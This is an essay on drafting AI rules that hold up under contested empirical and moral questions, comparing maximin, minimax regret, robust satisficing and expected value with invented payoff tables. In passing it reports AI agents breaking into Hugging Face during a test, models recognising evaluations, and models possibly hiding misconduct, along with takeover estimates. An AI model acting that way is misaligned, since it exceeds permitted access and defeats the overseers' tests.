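# Writing AI rules that hold up whichever way contested empirical or moral questions resolve

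## Contested questions that AI rules must act on before they are settled

Many proposed rules for artificial intelligence (AI) depend on questions that experts have not settled. A duty to test powerful models before release is easiest to justify if such models could do serious harm. A limit on how companies treat their AI systems makes sense only if some of those systems might suffer. A compulsory licence fee for training data fits best with the view that training on copyrighted works without permission infringes copyright. Lawmakers often have to vote before such questions are settled. They can respond by writing a hedged provision, a rule that performs acceptably under each serious answer to the contested question. The idea comes largely from research on planning under uncertainty, much of it about water supply and climate change, and legal scholars have begun to apply that research to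 AI.

On 5 October 2026, New York City's council had to consider AI rules while the size of the risk was still contested. All 51 members sat as one committee, for the first time since 2022, to weigh 10 bills on AI (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic the month before, testified that on the current path people would more likely than not lose control of advanced AI, and that human extinction could follow. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not say how big the risk was (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). They told the council instead that their systems already improve people's daily lives and that they concentrate on safety (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders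 voice alarms to NYC council*).

The sceptical view came from outside the chamber. President Trump had dismissed AI fears as a "hoax". The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a far more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Washington had no settled answer for the council to adopt either. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement among lawmakers in September, even after the heads of the leading AI companies had backed regulation. White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, reported that policymakers and developers were still divided that month over how to address safety without halting innovation.

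### Deep uncertainty

Researchers call this condition deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know or do not agree on how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the possibilities are. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes, which matters for AI because some of the disputes are moral.

Ordinary risk is different because the probabilities are known. A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but does know how likely each outcome is. For each bet, the player can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, then pick the bet with the highest total. Decision theorists call this maximising expected utility. A group can use this method only if its members accept the same probabilities, and the council's members did not. Coxon's and Turner's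 figures are personal judgments, since there is no record of past AI takeovers from which anyone could calculate a frequency.

A question that is open only for lack of data is different again. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals deployed in 2017. The tool had scored well in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Researchers could settle how well it worked by counting the missed cases, without a theory of machine intelligence.

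People disagree about how to interpret measurements of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told the New York council about OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an internal test. Those agents had earned reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. More scores of the same kind will not settle whether such scores are informative.

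### Three disputes and how each could end

People disagree about whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses them to build weapons or attack infrastructure, or because people lose control of them. The answer affects how much of a burden a rule can reasonably impose. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a 2026 bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, went much further. He suggested cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10 percent. A cut that large might be a reasonable precaution if catastrophe is a real prospect, but otherwise it would be a serious mistake.

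Philosophers and scientists also disagree about whether any AI system is, or could become, conscious. For lawmakers, the important question is whether a system is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. If it is, a company could wrong it in training, running or deleting it, and the law might have reason to protect it. But such protection would restrict owners without benefiting anyone if no system is sentient.

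The copyright dispute is over whether a developer infringes by copying protected books, images or music without permission to train a model. Rights holders can already demand consent or payment if it does, but otherwise they depend on whatever new right a legislature creates. The wording of an official document can imply an answer almost by accident. The paper from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists copyright infringement among the AI risks that have already had real-world effects, and if that phrase covers training, the list implies that training infringes.

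One disaster would prove that the people worried about AI's dangers were right, but the rule is supposed to prevent that disaster. Years without one would be only weak evidence about the next model, which may have abilities that earlier models lacked.

A court ruling or an amended statute will settle the copyright question, on a date that anyone can look up. But the answer applies only in that jurisdiction, so an American judgment on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, does not bind a court in Tokyo or Brussels. A ruling on one developer's conduct may also leave the next case open. A national legislature drafting an AI bill may be able to settle the question itself.

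Researchers may never settle whether AI systems are conscious. They have no agreed test, and a chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to write from people who describe theirs. Even if a test showed that a system was conscious, it would leave open how much the system's experiences should count next to those of a person or an animal, because no experiment measures that.

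These differences determine what a clause can wait for. A copyright provision can name a future event, such as a final judgment of the highest court, and specify what changes when it happens. A safety provision needs a measurement that changes before harm occurs, which is hard to choose while people dispute what the measurements mean. A provision on AI consciousness that applies only until science finds the answer could stay in force forever, so its drafter should write it as if it were permanent.

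### Agreeing on the decision instead of the assumptions

Decision-makers usually agree on the assumptions first and then choose. In climate planning, as Helgeson describes, analysts first forecast a region's climate in as much detail as they can, and officials then devise options to suit the forecast. In New York, this order would have required the council to agree on a probability of losing control before it voted. The vote would have either stalled over the number or relied on one that many members did not believe.

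The alternative starts from a policy already under consideration. Officials define adequate performance, and analysts work backwards to the conditions under which the policy would fall short. Helgeson illustrates this with a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The policy is to keep the existing system, and the standard is a 95 percent chance of meeting all demand in a given year. Analysts use a model of the reservoirs to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which reliability drops below that standard. This sorts the possible climates into two groups, "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", and the scientists need only judge how plausible the dry group is. People with different forecasts can agree on what to do so long as their forecasts fall in the same group. Robust decision making, a planning method that RAND researchers developed, builds a full procedure around working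 backwards from a policy.

The same check shows which AI disagreements matter to a rule. If a rule reduces the danger and is worth its cost at a one-in-three chance of takeover, it is also worth its cost at a better-than-even chance, so the council could ignore the gap between Turner and Coxon. The gap between Turner and a sceptic matters for an expensive rule but may not matter for a cheap one. Lawmakers can vote for audits whether they expect auditors to find something alarming or to clear the companies and calm the public. A Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, sponsored the House audit bill, though their joint sponsorship does not show whether they agree about the danger.

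Helgeson points out two drawbacks of this approach. Its coarse division of outcomes groups very different ones together (a slightly dry year and a ruinous drought both count as failure), and it may poorly suit any policy other than the one the analysis began with. The parties also still have to agree on what is good enough, even though they no longer need a shared forecast, and people who fear extinction and people who fear a stalled economy may not agree. Decision theorists offer rival standards, including maximin, which judges a rule by its worst outcome, and minimax regret, which judges it by how far it can fall short of the best rule available.

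### Doing nothing is also a bet

Passing no law, like passing one, can turn out well or badly depending on how the contested questions resolve. Without new rules, developers release models on their own judgment, which is fine if the models are harmless. They train on copyrighted works, and if a court later finds infringement, the copies and the models already exist. They treat AI systems as property, which wrongs at least some of them if any can suffer. Existing law still applies, and Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don’t Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, urges policymakers to enforce it against the harms that AI already causes. But lawmakers wrote most of it for other purposes, and leaving it unchanged is a choice about who bears the risk.

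Some kinds of inaction restrict later choices much more than others. In 2025 the US Senate considered a 10-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws and rejected it 99 to 1, StateScoop reported. A senator could have supported the ban without any view on how dangerous AI is, for instance to spare companies fifty sets of rules. The ban would still have been a large bet on that question, because states would have lost the power to respond to new evidence for ten years, whereas a state that simply waits keeps that power.

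### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The California background paper calls this timing problem an "evidence dilemma", a phrase it takes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by nearly 100 experts. Lawmakers who act early, on thin evidence, may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting may leave society unprepared, or capabilities may have advanced suddenly and made mitigation impossible.

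Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge improves, because by then the intervention no longer works. Lockdowns and border closures do the most good at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least. The same could hold for AI if abilities appear suddenly and systems spread fast. They cite OpenAI's o3 model as an example of a sudden advance. It solved over 25 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems, while earlier models had solved 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected those problems to resist AI for several years.

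Waiting may not bring better evidence either. Kokotajlo told the Senate that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so tests will soon provide almost no evidence of how they behave elsewhere. He expects developers to lose their current ability to follow a model's reasoning in the text it writes as it works. He also warned that models are becoming skilled enough at hacking to hide their own misconduct.

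The Hugging Face breach gives some support both to those who favour waiting for evidence and to their critics. It happened in July 2026, OpenAI took days to notice, and by September a Senate subcommittee was investigating the company's handling of it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The evidence came after the event, as critics of waiting predict. But the breach was also the kind of warning that supporters of waiting hope for, because it did limited damage and gave lawmakers a concrete case. In 2025 they had mostly laboratory experiments and forecasts.

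The pandemic comparison also assumes what people dispute, that frontier models are comparably dangerous. Officials close borders early because they already know that infections spread and kill. If intervention must always come before the evidence, almost any precaution is justified.

An early rule can also depend on a guess about the industry. Macgillivray noted in 2024 that a modern model cost upwards of $100 million to build from scratch, while one team had adapted a public model for $300 and claimed that the result performed not far below the leading systems of the time. A law that targets a handful of giant firms may suit an industry where models cost $100 million, but it would miss most developers if $300 is enough. A wrong guess can be hard to correct. Kolt and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to be difficult to amend, although it contains procedures for updating some of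 its provisions. Legislative time is also scarce, so a committee that spends its session on the risk of extinction may neglect the errors that simpler automated systems already make in hiring, housing and health care.

Despite the cost problem, Macgillivray does not advise lawmakers to wait. Macgillivray advises them to avoid regulation "that depends on a particular answer", and cites American fuel-economy law as a precedent. In 1975 Congress set fuel-economy targets without knowing whether carmakers could meet them, and left the methods open. Real-world fuel economy had almost doubled by 2022. The precedent fits AI only in part, because Congress was unsure whether the remedy was feasible, which is a milder doubt than whether the problem exists. The standards also stagnated from 1985 to 2011, and they were not the only pressure on carmakers.

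Waiting has value only if it produces information that could change the decision, and someone has to gather that information. Kokotajlo complained to the senators that METR, an outside evaluator, got six days on OpenAI's premises to examine one of several incidents. Evidence-seeking rules are appealing because their main purpose is to produce the facts that later decisions need.

California has gone roughly this way. In May 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the risks of frontier models possibly catastrophic but, for the moment, "speculative and remote". Later that year the state enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety problems to the state's emergency services office. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that by 27 October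 2026 legislators were questioning executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents, and were promising a "comprehensive" package of further bills. It is hard to tell how much the disclosure law contributed to that change of tone, since the Hugging Face breach was already national news.

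## What it means for a rule to hold up

A hedged provision has to perform acceptably under each serious answer, but people can mean different things by "acceptably". Some want a rule that never does worse than having no rule, and others mainly want to limit the damage if the worst happens. Decision theorists have turned these aims into exact criteria, and people who accept the same facts will often choose different rules if they use different criteria.

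### Four options in two possible worlds

The numbers in the table below are invented. A legislature is choosing among four options without knowing whether advanced models are harmless or dangerous. Each number is an option's total effect on society, in arbitrary units, compared with having no rule when the models are harmless.

| Option | Harmless world | Dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | −100 |
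| Disclosure | −2 | −70 |
| Licensing | −30 | −20 |
| Disclosure with a trigger for licensing | −5 | −35 |

Under the disclosure rule, developers must publish their safety plans and test results. Under licensing, they need government approval to release a powerful model. Licensing causes a loss of 30 in the harmless world because it delays useful products, and a loss of 20 in the dangerous world because officials miss some threats. The trigger rule, the last option, starts as disclosure and becomes licensing if a stated measurement, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, passes a set threshold. In the dangerous world it does worse than licensing because licensing starts late, and it would do worse still if the trigger failed.

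### Dominance and the "no regret" label

Each column of the table is a state of the world, or one possible answer to the contested question. One rule dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. When one rule dominates another, people can choose between them without agreeing on probabilities. If someone proposed a paperwork rule worth −10 and −75 in the two states, the legislature could drop it because the disclosure rule is better in both.

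Dominance rarely settles the choices that people argue about. Nothing in the table dominates having no rule, because having no rule is the best option in the harmless world. Likewise, a real rule doesn't dominate having no rule if it would make things worse overall when its premise is false.

Policy writers nevertheless promise something close to dominance when they call a measure "no regret". In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the phrase to many AI policies, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and early warning systems. They expect these to help whatever the future of AI. They also recommend a general test, which is that policies should stay helpful, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The invented disclosure rule fails even that milder test, because it loses 2 if models are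 harmless. Most people would accept so small a loss, but their accepting it doesn't show that the rule does no harm.

UKCIP's *Identifying adaptation options* (2007), guidance from a British climate adaptation programme, reserves "no-regrets" for measures that bring net benefits however much the climate changes. For example, a water company that repairs leaking pipes saves water in any climate. "Low-regrets" measures cost relatively little and pay off mainly if the climate does change, as when a developer builds in room for extra drainage. By these definitions, the disclosure rule is low-regrets, since it loses 2 in one world and gains 30 in the other.

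The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *No Regrets Options* uses a stricter definition for cuts in emissions. A measure counts as "no regrets" only if its net cost is negative before counting the climate damage it avoids. The panel concedes that cost studies have used the term differently, and that most left out some of the side effects and the costs of implementation. It also explains that such measures can exist only where markets or institutions are working badly, because in an efficient economy cutting emissions always means giving up something else.

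The same reasoning applies to disclosure. If publishing test results would be worth the cost even if models were harmless, there must be a reason developers don't already do it. Perhaps no company wants to go first, or buyers can't check companies' claims. A drafter who can identify such an obstacle has a case for calling the rule "no regret". Otherwise "low regret" is the accurate label, ideally with the cost stated beside it.

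Even a true no-regret rule may achieve very little. A rule worth 0 in the harmless world and −95 in the dangerous one would never do worse than having no rule, but it would leave nearly all of the danger in place. "No-regret" here compares a rule with having no rule, whereas decision theorists measure regret against the best available option. By that measure, this rule has a regret of 75 in the dangerous world, where licensing would limit the loss to 20.

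### Worst outcomes, largest regrets and a minimum standard

Maximin selects the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100 for no rule, −70 for disclosure, −35 for the trigger rule and −30 for licensing, so maximin selects licensing. Oddly, licensing has its worst outcome in the harmless world. It does 25 worse there than the trigger rule, but improves the worst outcome by 5.

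The maximin choice also doesn't depend on how unlikely the worst case is. If the chance of danger were one in a million, having no rule would have an expected loss of 0.0001, but licensing would still be the maximin choice, with an almost certain loss of 30. Some legal scholars have nevertheless proposed maximin for AI.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, trace the worst-case approach to Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Leonard Savage responded to its apparent conservatism in 1951 with minimax regret. The regret of rule x in state s is the best value that any available rule attains in s, minus the value of x in s. The best attainable value is 0 in the harmless world and −20 in the dangerous one, which gives these regrets:

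| Option | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Disclosure | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Licensing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Trigger rule | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Minimax regret selects the rule whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the trigger rule. The trigger rule is not the best rule in either world, but it is close to the best in both. Like maximin, minimax regret uses no probabilities, so it would select the trigger rule even if danger were almost certain or almost impossible.

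Someone who only wants to avoid an unacceptable result can use robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as asking what outcome would be good enough and then looking for the option that delivers it in the widest set of circumstances. Suppose the legislature decides it can tolerate a loss of up to 40. Licensing and the trigger rule stay within that limit in both worlds, while the other two options exceed it in the dangerous world.

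Which rules pass depends heavily on how large a loss the legislature could tolerate. With a limit of 70, disclosure would pass as well. With a limit of 33, only licensing would pass in both worlds, and with a limit of 25, nothing would.

### Expected value

Expected value, the roulette player's method, requires a probability. If p is the probability that models are dangerous, the options have these expected values:

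- no rule: −100p
- disclosure: −2(1 − p) − 70p = −2 − 68p
- trigger rule: −5(1 − p) − 35p = −5 − 30p
- licensing: −30(1 − p) − 20p = −30 + 10p

The best choice changes where two of these expressions are equal. Having no rule is best if p is below 0.0625, disclosure from there to about 0.079, the trigger rule from there to 0.625, and licensing above that.

People who can't agree on p need only agree on which band it falls in, as with the Boston reservoirs. If p is the chance of an AI takeover, Turner's estimate of one in three falls well inside the trigger rule's band. Coxon's estimate is only that p is above one half, so it could fall on either side of 0.625.

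Narayanan and Kapoor reject using such probabilities in AI policy because AI risk has neither a record of past cases nor a precise model like the one for poker. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. At the low end of the scale, such differences can change which option is best. In the invented table, a 1 percent chance favours no rule and a 10 percent chance favours the trigger rule.

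They also point out that nobody can reliably estimate the consequences of each policy, or even be sure whether some of those consequences are good or bad. This is a serious objection, but it applies to maximin and minimax regret as well, since they don't need probabilities but still depend on the payoffs.

The choice of criterion can shift the recommended date for full decarbonisation by decades. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components. They worked out the best emissions policy under each model, then tested every policy in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation by 2050. The policy that maximised expected welfare, with all models treated as equally likely, did so nearly thirty years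 later.

The difference arose because emitting too much carbon was much worse than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes more than was optimal caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting that much less. The invented table is lopsided in the same way. Passing no rule can turn out up to 80 worse than the best choice, whereas unnecessary licensing is 30 worse.

### A ban that hardly anyone supports

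Suppose a legislator proposes a fifth option, a ban on developing advanced models, worth −80 in the harmless world and 0 in the dangerous one. It would appeal only to the extremely cautious. Its worst outcome, which occurs if models are harmless, is below the floor of −40 and far below the worst outcome of licensing. It has the highest expected value only if p is above about 0.714.

But the ban raises the best attainable value in the dangerous world from −20 to 0, which adds 20 to the regret of every other option in that world. The largest regrets become 100 for no rule, 70 for disclosure, 35 for the trigger rule, 30 for licensing and 80 for the ban. Minimax regret now selects licensing, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A supporter of licensing could therefore get it selected by proposing a ban, even though the ban itself would not be chosen.

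Choices that change in this way violate Chernoff's condition, which requires that an option worth choosing remain worth choosing when other options are removed. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, includes an exercise in finding numbers for which minimax regret violates the condition. The numbers here do so, since licensing wins among all five options but loses when the ban is removed. Maximin, expected value and a fixed floor can't produce this reversal, because they score each rule only on its own payoffs.

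A defender of minimax regret could answer that the comparison should depend on what was possible. If a ban would have prevented the harm, people will ask afterwards why the legislature passed something weaker. That reply has some force when the extra option is feasible but much less when it could never have passed, so the legislature should at least settle which options are feasible before anyone calculates regrets.

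### The case for robust satisficing, and its weak points

Researchers who study deep uncertainty often recommend robust satisficing, but philosophers had paid it little attention when Mogensen and Thorstad examined it as a norm for long-term policy in *Tough enough?* (2022). They trace much of its appeal to a worry about relying on best guesses. The philosopher John Broome advises governments facing climate change to estimate the probabilities as best they can and then maximise expected value. But a policy that is ideal on that estimate may be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't exclude.

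In the invented example, a legislature whose best guess is a 5 percent chance of danger would pass no rule, for an expected value of −5. If the evidence is also compatible with a 40 percent chance, the expected value of having no rule could be as low as −40. The trigger rule has an expected value of −6.5 at 5 percent and −17 at 40 percent. It is 1.5 worse than no rule if the best guess is right, and 23 better if the higher figure is right.

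Some other criteria designed for imprecise probabilities don't remove the worry. Mogensen and Thorstad use a common philosophical image, a committee whose members each hold one of the probabilities that the evidence allows. One criterion permits any option that at least one member ranks first. If the members' probabilities range from 5 to 70 percent, it permits all four options in the original table, which gives no guidance. Another judges each option by its lowest expected value across the committee, so the extreme members alone determine the choice. Robust satisficing judges each option by how much of the committee finds it good enough, so the members in the middle count too.

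Measuring "how much of the committee" requires an analyst to decide how much weight to give each part of the range from 5 to 70 percent, because the range contains infinitely many probabilities. If the weights are themselves probabilities, the analyst can use them to average the range into a single probability of danger, as Savage pointed out. The legislature would then have the precise estimate it was assumed to lack.

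Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights need not be probabilities if no committee member holds the one correct view, because then there is no hidden truth to assign probabilities to. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. Researchers often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist.

An analyst who counts states of the world can't use this way out either, since exactly one state is the true one. If the floor in the invented table is −25, licensing meets it only in the dangerous world and the other three options meet it only in the harmless world, so all four tie. If the analyst then splits the harmless world in two, one in which AI resembles electricity and one in which progress stalls, with the same payoffs in each, licensing passes in one state of three and the others pass in two. Licensing would have won if the analyst had split the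 dangerous world instead, because counting states equally amounts to giving them equal probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why an option should be good enough, rather than the best, across a wide range of possible probabilities. Martin Starr's older domain criterion also favours robust options, but it still optimises, because it selects the option that is best for the largest share of those probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad compare it to plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, and robust satisficing to approval voting, in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like.

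A familiar weakness of plurality voting is that a majority can lose when it splits its votes between similar options. In one example, 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters split evenly and the tax alone wins.

The invented rules can produce the same result. With equal weight on every probability from 0 to 1, the trigger rule is best over about 55 percent of the range and licensing over 37.5 percent. Suppose the drafters add a second trigger rule that switches on slightly sooner, worth −6 and −33. The original is now best over about 25 percent of the range and the new version over 32 percent, so licensing wins with 35 percent. Approval voting avoids the problem. If an expected value of −25 or higher counts as good enough, the new version passes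 over about 70 percent of the range, the original over 67 percent and licensing over 50 percent.

This matters for legislation because a drafter can divide almost any rule into several versions. It also leads Mogensen and Thorstad to reject the usual practice at RAND of defining "good enough" as having small regret. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND defend that practice by arguing that decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish in retrospect. But under a limit on regret, proposing the ban can still change which other rules pass. If the legislature tolerates a regret of up to 30, licensing and the trigger rule both pass before anyone proposes the ban, but only licensing passes afterwards. A fixed floor of −40 admits both licensing and the trigger rule in either case.

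Another argument for a fixed floor when the stakes include catastrophe is that regret can be zero even when the outcome is catastrophic. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the planet uninhabitable and nothing could stop it, people would still call it a catastrophe, but regret would be zero because no available policy would do better.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that robust satisficing can serve as a requirement that leaves the final choice to other considerations, such as dominance. This answers the objection that a "good enough" standard could let a legislature pass one satisfactory rule when a better one is available with no added downside. But it doesn't always settle the choice. Licensing and the trigger rule both meet the floor of −40 and neither dominates the other, so the legislature still needs a reason to prefer one.

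Mogensen and Thorstad consider the most serious objection to be that an optimising norm might serve the same purpose. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting but worse than another method that needs no standard of "good enough". For instance, an analyst could compare the rules in pairs and look for one that beats each of the others over more than half of the range. The trigger rule does this among the original four options, but if the version that switches on sooner is available, that version wins instead. Robust satisficing gave the same winner with a standard of −25, but somebody had to choose that number. A floor is easier to defend if it corresponds to something people independently care about, such as avoiding mass deaths, than if an analyst picked it to make the method work.

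Experience is little help in choosing between the norms, because the methods are recent and the effects of the long-term policies they inform may not be clear for decades. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore rely mostly on intuitions about good choices to assess the norms, and they draw no firm conclusion.

### When small regret gives poor protection

Kurtz and van Parys show that minimax regret can protect people less well than trusting a forecast, although it sounds cautious. In their main example, a planner must choose a location for a hub using only a prediction of where its customers will be. Customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from the hub. The planner can trust the prediction and build at the customers' predicted average position, or can choose the location that minimises the largest regret.

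In the worked example, the regret-minimising location had a higher worst-case cost however far off the prediction might be, and did worse even when the prediction was exactly right. This is because regret leaves out any cost that no choice could have avoided. In this problem, it depends only on how far the hub is from the customers' true average position. If the customers are widely scattered, every location serves them badly, but the scatter adds nothing to regret. Minimising regret can therefore reduce protection in hard cases for a small gain in easy ones.

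A mild version occurs in the original invented table. A lawmaker who trusted a forecast of danger would choose licensing, whose worst outcome is −30, while minimax regret selects the trigger rule, whose worst outcome is −35. If we subtract 50 from every payoff in the dangerous world, as if no rule could prevent some of the harm, the regrets don't change. The trigger rule still has the smallest maximum regret, but its worst outcome is now −85, compared with −70 for licensing.

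This isn't obviously a mistake. Harm that no rule can prevent is not in itself a reason to prefer one rule to another, and subtracting 50 doesn't change the expected-value thresholds. But a further loss of 15 may hurt a society more when it has already lost 70. If so, the payoffs should reflect that. A lawmaker who mainly wants protection in a disaster should look at the worst outcomes as well as the regrets.

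The climate study by Rennels and colleagues shows that minimax regret can also be the more cautious choice. Under this criterion, faster emissions cuts were better because cutting too slowly cost much more than cutting too fast. Whether the criterion is cautious depends on where the large, avoidable losses lie.

Kurtz and van Parys also find that satisficing is often closer to worst-case planning than it appears. They study a version of satisficing in which costs may exceed a target in proportion to the error in the forecast. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, at least one solution to this version is also the best worst-case choice for some assumed size of error. Something similar happens with the invented rules. If the legislature keeps raising its floor until only one rule passes in both worlds, the remaining rule is licensing, which is also the maximin choice.

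### Which states make the list

Every criterion depends on which states of the world the analyst lists. A sceptic who lists only the harmless world will find that having no rule dominates every alternative. Someone who adds a terrible possibility can change the result of maximin without any evidence that the possibility is likely.

People may also leave out states in which the rule itself does the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licensing could leave a few companies in control of powerful models. Many products would then depend on the same model, and a single flaw could affect them all. Suppose the legislature adds a third state in which this is the main danger, with invented payoffs of −10 for no rule, −10 for disclosure, −30 for the trigger rule and −60 for licensing. Licensing's worst outcome is now −60, so maximin switches to the trigger rule. Licensing also falls below the floor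 of −40, leaving the trigger rule as the only one of the four original options that meets it in every state.

Nobody can list possibilities they haven't thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the argument that a rule that does well across known possibilities is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, but are unsure whether to accept it. Lawmakers can at least make their list of possibilities less one-sided by asking each rule's opponents to describe the world in which it would do the most harm, and then testing every option in that world.

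## Hedging when the disagreement is moral

The tables so far score every rule on one scale, its total effect on society. When people disagree about morality, they disagree about what belongs on that scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do. The tax would make people alive now poorer and people in the future better off. The government's members still don't know whether to pass it, because they don't know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's. This is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right or what matters rather than about facts.

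Observation may never settle a moral disagreement. New climate data could change the estimate of what a carbon tax does, but not how much a person born in 2150 should count. People do change their moral views, often after hearing an argument, but someone drafting a rule can't name an event that would show who was right.

Rival moral views may also lack a common scale. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, can call one act three times as bad as another. Kantian ethics classifies acts by whether they break the moral law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that Kantian ethics gives no figure for how many times worse murder is than lying.

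### Weighing moral views by confidence

MacAskill and colleagues would treat moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral view. A decision-maker assigns each view a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 and picks the option with the highest expected value, using confidence in place of probability. With confidence c and choiceworthiness v, the formula for option A is:

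expected choiceworthiness of A = c₁v₁(A) + c₂v₂(A) + … + cₙvₙ(A)

Suppose the legislators in the invented example agree on the facts, including a 1 percent chance that models are dangerous, but disagree about who counts. The narrow view counts only people alive now, while the wide view also counts later generations, whom a disaster would harm so much that every loss in the dangerous world is 200 times as large. Each option's score on a view is its expected value given the 1 percent chance of danger. The last column combines the two views for a legislator with 10 percent confidence in the wide one.

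| Option | Narrow view | Wide view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −1.0 | −200.0 | −20.9 |
| Disclosure | −2.7 | −142.0 | −16.6 |
| Trigger rule | −5.3 | −75.0 | −12.3 |
| Licensing | −29.9 | −69.7 | −33.9 |

The trigger rule ranks first overall, although it isn't the best option on either view. It stays first as long as confidence in the wide view is between about 4 and 82 percent, so legislators with very different convictions could all vote for it. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar choice, in which someone is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. They favour the option that is slightly wrong either way, because each alternative risks being extremely wrong.

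### Comparing what is at stake on different views

The calculation works because the two views differ only about whom to count. A loss to someone alive today has the same value on both views, so it can serve as a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues think this kind of overlap makes many comparisons possible. For example, two utilitarians may disagree about whether animals matter but agree on the value of saving a human life.

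Other pairs of views have no such unit. Some legislators may believe that nobody should expose others to a risk of disaster without their consent. That view provides no basis for scoring the option of passing no rule at −50 rather than −5,000, and the choice could determine the result.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every view equally by assuming that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same size on each. If the best option scores 1 on each view and the worst scores 0, a legislator with 10 percent confidence in the wide view gets totals of 0.90 for no rule, 0.89 for disclosure and 0.86 for the trigger rule, so the legislature would now pass nothing.

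Like minimax regret, Lockhart's method can pick a different winner when a losing option is added. The proposed ban scores −79.2 on both views, far below every other option on the narrow view. Including it makes the other options look closer together on that view, and the trigger rule then wins with 0.95, even though the ban comes last and nobody's moral views have changed.

MacAskill and colleagues object that giving moral views equal say misrepresents what people believe. In their example, a world with 100 humans and no animals is worth 100 whether or not animals count. Adding 800 animals raises the value to 500 if they do. If both views are rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the view that animals count now values the 100 humans at only 20, when it had valued them at 100. Where views are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues would give their scores the same variance (a measure of spread) across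 all possible options. But there are infinitely many possible options, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may be no non-arbitrary way to weight them.

### Small confidence in enormous stakes

A common scale creates a different problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. Almost any moral view could determine a decision if its supporters claimed large enough stakes. For example, if the wide view multiplied losses by a million instead of 200, a legislator with only one-in-5,000 confidence in it would have to vote for licensing.

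Infinite stakes are a worse problem for the formula. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 percent confident in utilitarianism and 1 percent confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means a score of minus infinity, Doug must let the ten people die. But he should also have some confidence that failing to save them is absolutely wrong. Both options then have an expected score of minus infinity, so the formula can't rank them.

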